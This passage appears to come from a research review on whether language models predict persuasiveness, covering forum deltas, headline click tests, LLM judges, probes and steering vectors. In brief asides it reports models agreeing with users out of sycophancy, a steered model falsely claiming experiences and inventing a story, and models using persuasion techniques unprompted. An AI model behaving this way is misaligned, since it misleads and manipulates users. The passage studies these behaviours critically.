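Kappa is then $(p_o - 0.5)/0.5$, or twice the accuracy minus one. GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was wrong on 41.1 percent of replies. Its accuracy was therefore 58.9 percent, about nine percentage points above chance, and its kappa was $2 \times 0.589 - 1 = 0.178$. The weakest model was wrong on 46.1 percent.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 both had overall error rates of about 45 percent, but they made very different mistakes. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite usually erred by accepting replies that had failed. It accepted 75 percent of those, and 84 percent of the replies that had worked. GLM-4.7 usually erred by rejecting replies that had worked. It accepted 38 percent of those, and 27 percent of the replies that had failed.

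The observer prompt made all eight models more sceptical. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite changed its answer on 59 percent of the replies, and now said "yes" to only 24 percent of those that had succeeded and 17 percent of those that had failed. Its error rate barely moved, from 45.6 to 46.8 percent, so the prompt largely determined how often this model said "yes" but had little effect on whether it said so to the right replies. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster treats the argument as if a user had made it, and agrees because of the same tendency to agree that models show in ordinary conversation.

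### The cues people and models relied on

Chen and colleagues then fitted one regression to the posters' decisions and another to the models' first-person decisions, using the same nine text features. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means a delta was more likely when the feature was stronger. An asterisk marks ratios that did not differ significantly from 1.

| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
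| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Novelty (reply shares few words with the post) | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Confident wording, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99* | 1.16 |

Posters and models both favoured long replies with links. They differed most clearly on novelty. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new words, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the post's wording. The result for posters fits what Tan and colleagues found on the same forum. Models also reacted to features of the original post that made little difference to whether the poster was persuaded. For example, they treated people who wrote "I" and "my" often as easier to persuade.

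The evidence on formatting and confident wording is much weaker than the summary in Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. They describe models as more responsive to formatting than posters, but the odds ratios for the two groups are almost identical. The models' ratio is statistically significant and the posters' narrowly misses significance, which is unsurprising because the models' regression pools the decisions of eight models. For confident wording, the posters' ratio is significant and the models' is not, but that doesn't show the two ratios differ. An odds ratio of 1.07 is also only a small advantage for words such as "certainly", and the replies that used them may have differed in other ways.

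Emotional appeals produced a larger gap. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 percent of posters, but models judged only 24 percent of them persuasive on average. Only about 60 replies, or 1 percent of the data, were of this kind, so the posters' figure could easily be off by ten points. Models judged replies persuasive more often than posters did when the replies combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals. When a reply appealed to reason, emotion and credibility together, models found it persuasive 66 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for posters.

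### Why agreement among models proves little

The eight models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the posters. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55. This agreement does not by itself show that the models have noticed something real and the posters are erratic, or justify trusting a majority vote of several models.

But models can agree because they share a mistake. Two models that always choose the longer reply would agree every time, and on ChangeMyView they would both be wrong about 40 percent of the time. Models learn from overlapping text, including the same popular advice about persuasion, so they are likely to share mistakes.

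Dooskin measured the problem directly. The company Squoosh, where Dooskin works, offers predictions of which web-page design will win a test, so it had every reason to want good results. Different models and prompts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, but with the outcomes of real tests at only about 0.2. If votes have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ of them carry about as much information as

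$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Dooskin estimates that a panel of 16 votes was worth about two, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.47. At that correlation, even a thousand votes would be worth only slightly more than two.

Repeating the test does not help either. In one check, all 31 of the panel's unanimous verdicts that could be compared with an earlier run came out the same, yet the unanimous verdicts in that check had a kappa of −0.10 against the real outcomes. Fifteen human experts also agreed with each other, at a kappa of 0.53, but scored no better than chance. These tests compared page designs, where wording was at most part of the difference, but any panel of similar judges can agree without being accurate.

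### Noisy labels and single replies

Chen and colleagues' test probably makes models look worse than they are, partly because a delta is a noisy label. It depends on a single poster, and they acknowledge counting a reply as a failure if it changed the poster's mind only after more discussion.

The effect of such noise is easy to estimate. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the errors have nothing to do with the model's answers, then with balanced labels

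$$\kappa_{\text{measured}} = (1-2e)\,\kappa_{\text{true}}$$

If 20 percent of the labels were wrong, GPT-5.5's measured kappa of 0.178 would correspond to a true kappa of about 0.30, so label noise could hide a fair amount of skill. But the noise would have to be extreme, with 41 percent of the labels wrong, for a perfect model to score 0.178. Much of what determines whether a poster awards a delta may also be missing from the text, such as their mood or how firmly they held the view.

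Judging replies one at a time is also harder than choosing between two, because the model has to decide how strong a reply must be to get a "yes". Suppose a model's impressions of the strength of winning and losing replies follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. If the model has no bias towards "yes" or "no", it will be right with probability $\Phi(d/2)$ on single replies and $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ on pairs, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. An accuracy of 58.9 percent on single replies then implies about 62 percent on pairs. The calculation can also correct for a model's bias towards "yes". With this correction, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GLM-4.7 both come out at about 59 percent, even though they make opposite mistakes.

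Labruna and colleagues' results on 807 pairs from the same forum are close to these estimates. They first asked models directly which of two messages was more persuasive, and the models usually chose whichever came second. Accuracy was 78 to 85 percent when the winning message came second, 31 to 38 percent when it came first, and 56 to 60 percent when the order was random. A test that always put the winning message second would therefore have greatly overstated the models' ability.

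Scoring each message separately and comparing the scores worked slightly better. With the original post for context, five models picked the winner in 59 to 62 percent of pairs. Asking about six persuasion strategies in turn and averaging the scores raised the best result to 62.8 percent, and training a small classifier on those scores raised it to 64.5 percent. That was still slightly below the 65.1 percent that Tan and colleagues' word-comparison classifier reached in 2016.

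Models did no better at forecasting a discussion's outcome halfway through. *Change My View?* reports that two Llama 3.1 models did worse than the reference forecast, even after the researchers rescaled the models' probabilities to fit the data. Most of the models in these two studies are from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, asking a model to choose between two texts is not enough by itself to make it good at predicting deltas.

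### Headlines with measured clicks

Scores are much higher when the outcome is clicks on headlines. Between 2013 and 2015, the news site Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses 2,892 pairs of headlines from these tests. Within each pair, the article, image and opening paragraph were the same, so only the headline varied.

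| Method | Picked the headline with more clicks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Classifier that counts words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Classifier using a numerical summary of each headline's meaning | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Opus 5.5's score corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, more than twice GPT-5.5's on ChangeMyView. People seem to score well below Opus. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used tests from the same site and reports that survey respondents did not do significantly better than random guessing. Opus therefore has some ability to predict which headline will attract readers.

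Opus may not do as well on arguments. Thousands of people saw each headline, so differences in individual readers' tastes mostly cancelled out, whereas a delta depends on one person. Jung and An also chose the most clearly separated pair of headlines from each test. Opus scored 67 percent on the third of pairs with the smallest gaps in clicks, against 78 percent on the third with the largest. In addition, people can click on a headline without changing their opinion. A headline can win clicks by leaving out the one fact that readers want to know, which would be a poor way to argue for a policy.

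The smallest trained model in the bottom rows of the table has only 0.6 billion parameters, yet it beat Opus by 11 points after learning from past clicks. Asking Opus to reason at length and taking the majority of five answers brought its accuracy only to 73.7 percent on a sample of 600 pairs. The wording of a headline contains a lot of information about how many people will click, and a prompted model uses only part of it.

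For example, headlines with a question mark tended to lose in the real tests, with a correlation of −0.17 between having one and winning. Opus also tended to choose against them, but less than half as strongly (−0.07). When asked which headline it would click, Qwen3-8B favoured questions (+0.08). After training on clicks, it reached −0.17 with the same prompt. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which asks a model to estimate click rates instead of choosing winners, also finds that the model underestimates the effect. Question headlines lowered the real click rate by about 0.12 percentage points, but the model's raw estimates showed a drop of about 0.05.

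The headline tests also help address the objection that role-play hides what a model knows. Jung and An asked each of three other models which headline it would click and which headline got more clicks. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51 percent on the first question, barely better than guessing, and 61 percent on the second. The gap was smaller for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 66 percent on the first and 68 percent on the second.

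Giving a model a detailed character to play can be worse still. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) had models score Upworthy headlines either as a generic reader or as a panel of ten fictional people with different demographic profiles. In tests with a clear winner, GPT-4.1 picked it 62 percent of the time as a generic reader and 42 percent as the panel, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked it 55 and 39 percent of the time. So the objection is partly right, because role-play hides some of what models know, especially weaker models. But role-play probably does not explain most of the poor results on ChangeMyView, where the observer prompt made models more sceptical without making Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite any more accurate.

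### Experiments that measured attitudes

Neither clicks nor deltas directly measure a change in attitude. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. Three small models, the newest from 2025, predicted how each participant would answer, given that person's profile. Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two ordinary regressions fitted to the human data.

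The simulated answers looked realistic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models missed a typical person's answer by 24 to 26 points, and the regressions missed by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, while the regressions' were off by about 4. Persuasion research needs accurate estimates of that change, which is measured as a difference between groups. A model can describe someone's views on climate policy quite well and still predict poorly whether a message would change them.

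When Li and Ji gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The models also overstated the link between beliefs and actions. Belief in climate change correlated with taking action at 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. A model that makes this mistake will predict that any message that changes beliefs also changes behaviour. Stronger models may estimate effects better, but realistic simulated answers would not be evidence of that.

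### Using a model to score persuasion

Testing texts on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that rates or labels texts in place of human raters. An LLM judge is reasonable for counting common devices if it has been checked against human labels for each device. A single kappa across all devices is not enough. In the GPT-4o results, the judge was good at spotting Socratic questions, but there was almost no evidence of how well it spotted metaphors.

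An LLM judge can also stand in for human raters' opinions of how persuasive a text seems. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 percent of the time, while an LLM judge matched the majority's choice 72 percent of the time. These figures slightly overstate the judge's advantage, because a majority's choices are more consistent than an individual's. If everyone matched the underlying consensus equally often, 56 percent agreement between pairs of people would mean that each person matched it about 67 percent of the time, so the judge was still at least as good as one more human rater.

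Researchers go wrong when they report such a score as a persuasive effect, because raters can prefer text for reasons that have little to do with the strength of its case. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports 192 debates between people and models. Models dominated the crowd's ranking of who was more persuasive, but did substantially worse under a formal system that decided who had won the argument logically. Neither ranking shows which debaters changed anyone's mind. A judge that learned to match the crowd would reward fluent text, and no one would know whether that text persuades people.

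Models are particularly unreliable at judging their own work. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), models rewrote partisan news to make it more acceptable to the other side, then predicted how readers would respond. Some rewrites helped, but the models consistently overestimated how much. A tester should therefore use a different model as the judge, though it may share many of the same preferences.

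Some precautions are easy to take. The tester can show each pair in both orders and count only the choices that stay the same, and can ask which text did better instead of asking the model to play a reader. Letting the model decline close calls may also help, but the evidence is thin. In Dooskin's main tests, verdicts backed by a large majority of the panel had a kappa of 0.31 on the statistically reliable outcomes, but a smaller follow-up that counted only unanimous verdicts found no skill.

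Training a model on past outcomes helps more than any of these precautions. Jung and An's Qwen3-8B scored 78 percent, well above Opus 5.5, after training on about 1,900 sets of tested headlines, only a quarter of the training data. An organisation with a large archive of tested messages could train its own small judge, but would need to check it again for each new audience or type of message.

Without such an archive, a judge can still narrow a hundred drafts to ten for testing on readers. It is much less suited to testing whether a particular device works. Suppose a tester adds a rhetorical question to 500 notices and has a judge compare them with the originals. Using more notices will average out the judge's random errors, but if the judge simply favours questions, as the untrained Qwen3-8B did, the result will only measure that bias more precisely. An overall accuracy of 72 percent does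 not rule out such a bias. To check for it, the tester would have to compare the judge's verdicts with readers' behaviour on messages with and without questions, and by then would have much of the data needed to measure the device's effect without a judge.

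## Looking for persuasive patterns inside the model

Qwen3-8B was poor at choosing between headlines until Jung and An trained it on clicks. Before training, it may have had no information about what attracts readers, or it may have had the information without using it in its answer. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the information there, and can change the activations to see whether the model writes differently. Outsiders have this access only when developers publish the model's weights, so most of the evidence below comes from Llama and Qwen models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

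### How to build a linear probe

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of a few thousand numbers that feeds into the next layer. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of those numbers predicts some property of the text. Building a probe takes four steps.

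1. Collect texts and label them, for example 100 clinic notices that contain a rhetorical question and 100 that don't.
2. Run each text through the model and save the activation at one chosen layer and token. Many researchers choose the last token, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's activation can draw on all of it.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activation.
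4. Test the classifier on new texts, preferably from a different source.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$P(\text{rhetorical} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. With three or more classes, each class has its own row of weights in a matrix $W$, and $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

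A simpler method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of the texts without the property, $\mu_-$, from the average activation of the texts with it, $\mu_+$:

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

Each new text then gets the score $w \cdot h$. With either method, $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and a text scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction.

Probes need to be tested on new texts because they can fit their training texts without finding a real pattern. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B has about 3,000 weights, so with 200 training texts, some setting of those weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. A high score on new texts shows that the model contains easily extracted information that distinguishes the groups, but this may not be the intended property. For example, if the notices with rhetorical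 questions are longer, a probe can succeed by measuring length. Even if a probe has found the right property, that doesn't show that the model uses it when writing.

### Probes on persuasive conversations

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes to detect whether a persuader succeeds, which kind of appeal the persuader makes (logical, emotional or based on credibility), and the listener's personality. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, about 100 for each class. The probes used activations from a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed the transcripts. Llama had not written or taken part in the conversations, so the probes can only show what a model represents when it reads persuasion, not when it persuades.

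The researchers tested the probes on two collections. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between GPT-based agents, typically about ten turns long. PersuasionforGood contains human conversations about donating to Save the Children, which average 20 turns. Petrova and colleagues also studied this setting. After each turn, the outcome probe estimated the probability of success from the conversation so far.

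On DailyPersuasion, the probe's AUROC was low for most of the conversation and then jumped, reaching a perfect 1 at the second-to-last turn. In the human conversations, the AUROC peaked at turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners typically say whether they will donate, and was lower towards the end. Asking Llama directly whether the persuasion had worked gave peaks at about the same turns.

The evidence for the strategy probe is weaker. GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed about the strategies with a kappa of only 0.33, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had no reliable labels to test against. They instead compared the average mix of strategies found at each turn, and the probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than the prompted Llama's was. But two judges can find the same mix and still disagree about individual messages, for instance if each labels a different half of them emotional.

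The personality probes had mixed results, and no method was consistently best across the five traits. This isn't surprising, since a short chat about a charity reveals little about whether somebody is conscientious.

### Detecting agreement instead of persuasiveness

The outcome probe seems to detect whether the listener has agreed rather than whether the persuader's message was good. Its scores peak when listeners announce their decision. It can also classify a listener's utterance as persuaded or not with 91 percent accuracy from that utterance alone, without any of the persuader's messages.

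Two further checks by Jaipersaud and colleagues support this reading. When they deleted single words from listeners' replies, removing "No" or "Not" strongly changed the probe's estimate. In one failed conversation, the estimated probability of success fell when the listener refused, then rose again when the two people exchanged friendly goodbyes. A similar probe at the clinic would respond to "All right, I'll come on Saturday" but wouldn't show which notice had brought the patient in.

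A writer can't use the probe to tell which of two messages is stronger, but it is still useful for its original purpose of finding the moment in a long conversation when somebody changes their mind. It can do this with much less compute than a model that has to answer a question about every turn.

The low AUROC in the early turns doesn't show that Llama fails to encode persuasive quality, even though the persuader has usually made several arguments by the middle of a conversation. In DailyPersuasion, a GPT model played both the persuader and the listener, so the quality of the early arguments may have had little effect on how the conversation ended.

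The test data have other problems. Most conversations in both collections ended in success, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failures. In PersuasionforGood, this meant that people wrote the successes and a model wrote some of the failures, so a probe could partly separate the two by detecting who wrote them. Accuracy on the original DailyPersuasion mix can also mislead, because a probe that nearly always answers "persuaded" will score well when most conversations succeed. One version of the probe, which was heavily biased towards that answer, was right about 97 percent of complete conversations, while the main version was right about 95 percent.

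A better test would use texts that contain no response from the reader, such as the Upworthy headlines. Researchers could train a probe on the model's activations for some headlines and test it on headlines for other articles. The probe would have to beat the 69.4 percent that Jung and An's word-counting classifier reached to show that the model encodes more about a headline's likely effect than can be predicted from the headline's vocabulary.

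### More than one direction for rhetorical questions

The labels for a probe of a single rhetorical device depend only on the text, not on the listener's answer. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information. Their two datasets contain 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the preceding tweet, and 971 questions from Reddit, each with the surrounding paragraph. The main models were Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B.

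The probes worked well within each dataset. The trained classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9 on new Twitter questions and 0.8 to 0.85 on new Reddit questions. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other reached about 0.7 to 0.8, which suggests that the models represent something about rhetorical questions that carries over between the two websites.

The models do not seem to have a single "rhetorical question" direction that both sets of probes found. Yao and colleagues applied a Twitter probe and a Reddit probe to the same questions and compared the 20 percent that each ranked highest. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which Tan and colleagues had used to match forum replies. It was often below 0.2, which means that no more than a third of the questions on one list were also on the other. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was only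 0.2 to 0.4, where 1 would mean that they were identical and 0 that they were at right angles.

Some overlap is inevitable because both probes tend to rank rhetorical questions above informational ones. In the Reddit data, 63 percent of the questions are rhetorical. If the scores followed bell curves, each probe had an AUROC of 0.8, and the probes had nothing else in common, the expected Jaccard similarity between their top-scoring fifths would be about 0.16. The measured overlap was often not much higher, so the two probes barely agreed on which rhetorical questions were the most rhetorical.

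The probes' top-ranked questions suggest that the Reddit direction responds to questions that structure an argument, and the Twitter direction to short questions with a certain form. The Reddit direction ranked first a paragraph on human self-importance in which "Who but us cares?" introduces a step in a long argument. The Twitter direction's top result was a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking, which the Reddit direction ranked 230th. Its second was a paragraph whose question human annotators had labelled as a real request for information, and its third was a two-sentence comment that begins "Wait, what?"

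Part of the disagreement could be noise, since the Reddit probes were trained on only 384 texts. Training two probes on random halves of the same dataset would show how much. Both directions may also partly measure length. The average Reddit paragraph has 58.5 tokens, but the top 1 percent average 189 under the Reddit direction and 126 under the Twitter direction. Yao and colleagues take the higher Reddit figure as a rough sign that the Reddit direction captures extended argument, but both figures are more than double the average.

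A probe's high AUROC doesn't show that the model represents a rhetorical device with a single internal feature. This matters for persuasion because a rhetorical question that sets up an argument may affect readers differently from one asked as a throwaway joke. The labels mark only whether a question is rhetorical, so even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether the model encodes the question's likely effect.

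### From reading to steering

To find out whether a direction affects what a model writes, researchers add it to the activations during writing. The added direction is called a steering vector. If $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $v$ is the vector, the model continues its computation with

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should increase the property and a negative one should reduce it. If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes repetitive or incoherent.

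Yao and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-32B with the difference-of-means direction from the Twitter data. They gave the model 400 conversational contexts and told it to reply to each with one short question. GPT-5.1 then rated each question from 1 (purely factual) to 10 (strongly rhetorical). The ratings generally rose with $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 4.5$, they averaged around 7 for several of the layers where the researchers added the vector, though adding it at other layers had much less effect.

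This is better evidence than the probes alone that the direction is related to rhetorical questions. However, the model was instructed to ask a question in every case, so the test shows that steering changes the kind of question it asks, but not whether steering would add rhetorical questions to ordinary prose. The rating instructions also described the top score partly as having a "highly persuasive tone", so the experiment also tests for persuasive language, as judged by an LLM. Yao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and warn that a direction that separates two kinds of text may not be usable to control the model.

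Such tests would be more convincing if they compared the results with those from random vectors, because any large disturbance to the activations can change how a model writes. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which studies how readily models agree with users, compares each steering vector with random vectors at the same strength.

It also matters what text the vector is built from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of vector: those built from instructions, those built from the resulting answers, and those built from both. A vector built from requests to persuade might capture the aim of persuading, while one built from advertisements might capture only their style.

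### Steering for empathy and negotiation

Researchers usually choose which layer to steer by trying several. *From Passive to Persuasive* (Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo, 2025) instead chooses it with attribution patching, which estimates how much each activation contributes to a particular choice of words. The paper's system is called STAR (Steering via Attribution and Representation).

STAR begins with short unfinished dialogues, such as one in which Person A says that floods destroyed entire villages and Person B replies "That's". A sympathetic model should continue with "devastating", not "fine". The model's preference is

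$$\Delta = \log p(\text{devastating}) - \log p(\text{fine})$$

The direct way to find the source of this preference is to run the model on a mismatched prompt, replace one activation with the corresponding activation from the matching prompt, and see how much $\Delta$ changes. Repeating this for every activation is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once, using the slope of $\Delta$ with respect to each activation $a$:

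$$\text{change in } \Delta \approx (a_{\text{match}} - a_{\text{mismatch}}) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a}$$

With 64 such dialogues, the method picked layers 2 to 4 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Chebrolu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes empathy and negotiating style in specific places, but the results may have a simpler explanation. The earliest layers hold little more than the words of the prompt, so replacing activations there is close to replacing the prompt itself, which would change the next word whatever the model did in later layers.

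Each steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations on two small sets of texts. For emotional support, one set contained sympathetic replies and the other contained cold ones such as "Okay, that event occurred." Adding the vector at the chosen layer and strength for the last 15 tokens raised a classifier's estimate that the text was positive from 0.50 to 0.92. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 18 to 55, which suggests that the replies were less fluent.

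Three people rated replies to text messages for content, fit with the conversation, emotional tone and naturalness. The table shows the average overall scores, from 1 to 5, for single replies.

| Method | Replies rated | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at the chosen layer | 46 | 3.53 |
| Steering at every layer and token | 17 | 2.76 |
| No steering | 13 | 2.54 |
| Instruction to be supportive | 12 | 2.20 |

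The samples are very small. STAR scored significantly higher than both the instruction and steering everywhere. Its lead of 0.99 over the unsteered model was larger than its lead over steering everywhere, but was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The instruction scored surprisingly low, 0.34 below the unsteered model, but the standard error was about 0.54, so the true difference could easily be zero or favour the instruction. The classifier also rated the instructed replies no more positive than the unsteered ones. In this test, STAR therefore beat an instruction that may have had no effect. These results don't support Chebrolu and colleagues' suggestion that the instruction scored low because prompting makes only surface changes that raters don't value. The name Llama-3.1-8B normally refers to the version of the model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions.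 If they used that version, it would explain why the instruction failed.

The claim that steering has much larger effects over several turns relies on the same weak comparison. In longer conversations, about 78 percent of replies were positive for both the steered and unsteered models, compared with 33 percent for the instructed model, so the vector can't have caused the difference.

Some of the steered replies were odd. When one person said they were sledding with their roommates, the steered model expressed delight and added, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." The vector made the model's replies warmer whether or not the situation called for warmth.

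In the negotiation experiment, the steered model played a buyer on Craigslist, a classified ads site, and another model played the seller. The table shows how often different kinds of wording appeared in the buyer's message, and how the final price compared with the price people had agreed on in the original negotiation.

| | No steering | Instruction | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 15% | 38% | 44% |
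| Hedges | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| Apologies | 8% | 18% | 31% |
| Indirect requests | 11% | 24% | 37% |
| Direct wording | 48% | 30% | 19% |
| Price, from the buyer's point of view | 0.31% worse | 0.40% better | 0.52% better |

Steering clearly changed the wording, but it improved the price by only 0.83 percentage points over the unsteered model, or about $1.25 on a $150 item. Neither the price nor the rate of agreement differed significantly between STAR and the instruction. In longer negotiations, the seller had instructions to make a sensible counter-offer to a buyer who was polite and gave good reasons. Even then, although the vector made the buyer much more polite, Chebrolu and colleagues found no significant difference in price or agreement between the steered and unsteered models.

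### When steering is unreliable

Rhetorical questions are among the easiest to steer of the persuasive patterns that researchers have tried to steer. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built steering vectors for 36 style features and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with LLM judges supplying all the scores. Rhetorical questions were among the ten most steerable features in both models, along with bullet points and a formal tone. Rhyme and conditional sentences were among the ten least steerable. The researchers suggest that steering works best for features that affect a whole text and that models already use often.

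Many vectors had a much weaker effect on new tasks, especially writing summaries. Subbiah and colleagues extracted them from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, then applied them while the models wrote emails and summaries. Applying two vectors together reduced each feature's average score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the method. With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the features. So a tester who wants a clinic notice to be confident, vivid and full of questions can't just add three vectors together.

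*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) offers a way to predict some of these failures before steering. A steering vector is the average of many differences between paired examples. Across 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated the positive and negative examples well.

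Yao and colleagues found that rhetorical questions don't lie along one direction, yet it is easy to steer a model into writing them. This is probably because a steering vector only has to make the model write one kind of rhetorical question, while a probe has to recognise every kind that people write. Braun also found that different styles of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector that works is therefore one way to produce a behaviour, and may not be how the model normally produces it.

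*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) describes work by Frising and Balcells in which directions for personality traits also made effective probes but weaker steering vectors. Reducing a trait can be harder than increasing it. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering a model towards altruism made it sound more generous and share more money, while steering it away had weaker and more variable effects. If the same is true of persuasive wording, testers may not get a plain version of a message by subtracting a vector.

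Steering isn't generally better than prompting, either. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored higher than prompting the same kind of model for expressing personality traits (90.8 to 87.9) but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 to 89.1). Steering is useful for persuasion research mainly because a tester can adjust its strength in small steps, which is hard to do with instructions.

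### Steered text and human readers

People notice steered style. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama-3-8B towards six emotions at eight strengths and collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering made the target emotion seem stronger while the text remained easy to understand. The effect was largest for disgust and fear and very small for surprise. The readers rated the text's tone and clarity, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more fearful message would have changed anyone's opinion.

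The closest evidence on opinions comes from research on companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-70B to be more or less "relationship-seeking", a trait that included humour, simulated emotion and talking about itself. They randomly assigned 3,534 people in Britain to different steering strengths. Some had one conversation, and others had one every weekday for four weeks.

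After four weeks of conversations, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the model felt more understood than those who used relationship-avoiding versions, by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. They were also sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points, and thought of AI more as a friend and less as a tool, but they didn't find the model more helpful. Attachment was strongest when the vector was applied at moderate strengths.

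This experiment shows that a steering vector can change how people feel and what they think about AI. It can't separate the effects of style from those of content, and Kirk and colleagues did not design it to. The conversations were unscripted, so steering could change what the models said as well as how they said it. For example, a model that claims to have had its own experiences gives users a new, false reason to regard it as a friend.

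Nobody in this research has yet found a direction that changes how persuasive a message is while the facts stay the same. To look for one, a tester could give a model a fixed list of facts and have it write messages with a candidate direction added, with a random direction of the same strength added, and with nothing added. Someone would then have to check that every version contained the same facts and was about the same length, before randomly assigning readers to a version and measuring their opinions. The checking could be the hardest part, because steering can make a model invent things. In one of STAR's failures, the steered model replied to a message about beach plans with a made-up story about men who had been drinking all day.

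## Observing which patterns a model uses unasked

A tester can measure how often a model uses persuasive patterns unasked by asking it ordinary questions, such as whether a flu vaccine is worth having, and counting the patterns in its answers. This doesn't require access to the model's activations. Steering experiments show that researchers can push a model towards rhetorical questions, but not how often it would write them without steering. A sound audit of this kind of unasked use has five steps.

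1. Collect questions that people really ask and that contain no request to persuade. Cover several topics, because a model may write differently about depression and about advertising.
2. Collect human answers to the same questions, of about the same length. Answers from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, are safest, because a model may have helped to write later ones.
3. Define each pattern, then have the same people or the same program label both sets of answers without knowing which is which. Count per 1,000 words, since long answers contain more of everything.
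4. Check a sample of the labels by hand, separately for human and model text. A program can be accurate on one and poor on the other.
5. Compare the rates by topic and by model, allowing for the fact that people differ from one another too. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) scales each gap between model and human text by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

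### Everyday questions

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) followed most of this procedure. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on simple explanations, mental health, marketing and politics, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. One question was why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. Simulated users continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3 wrote the replies. Only half of the 6,000 conversations included an instruction to persuade the user.

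Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled up to three techniques, from a list of 40, in each reply and in each of 372 popular comments on the original posts. The table shows how often techniques appeared when nobody had asked the models to persuade.

| | Models' replies | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Any technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
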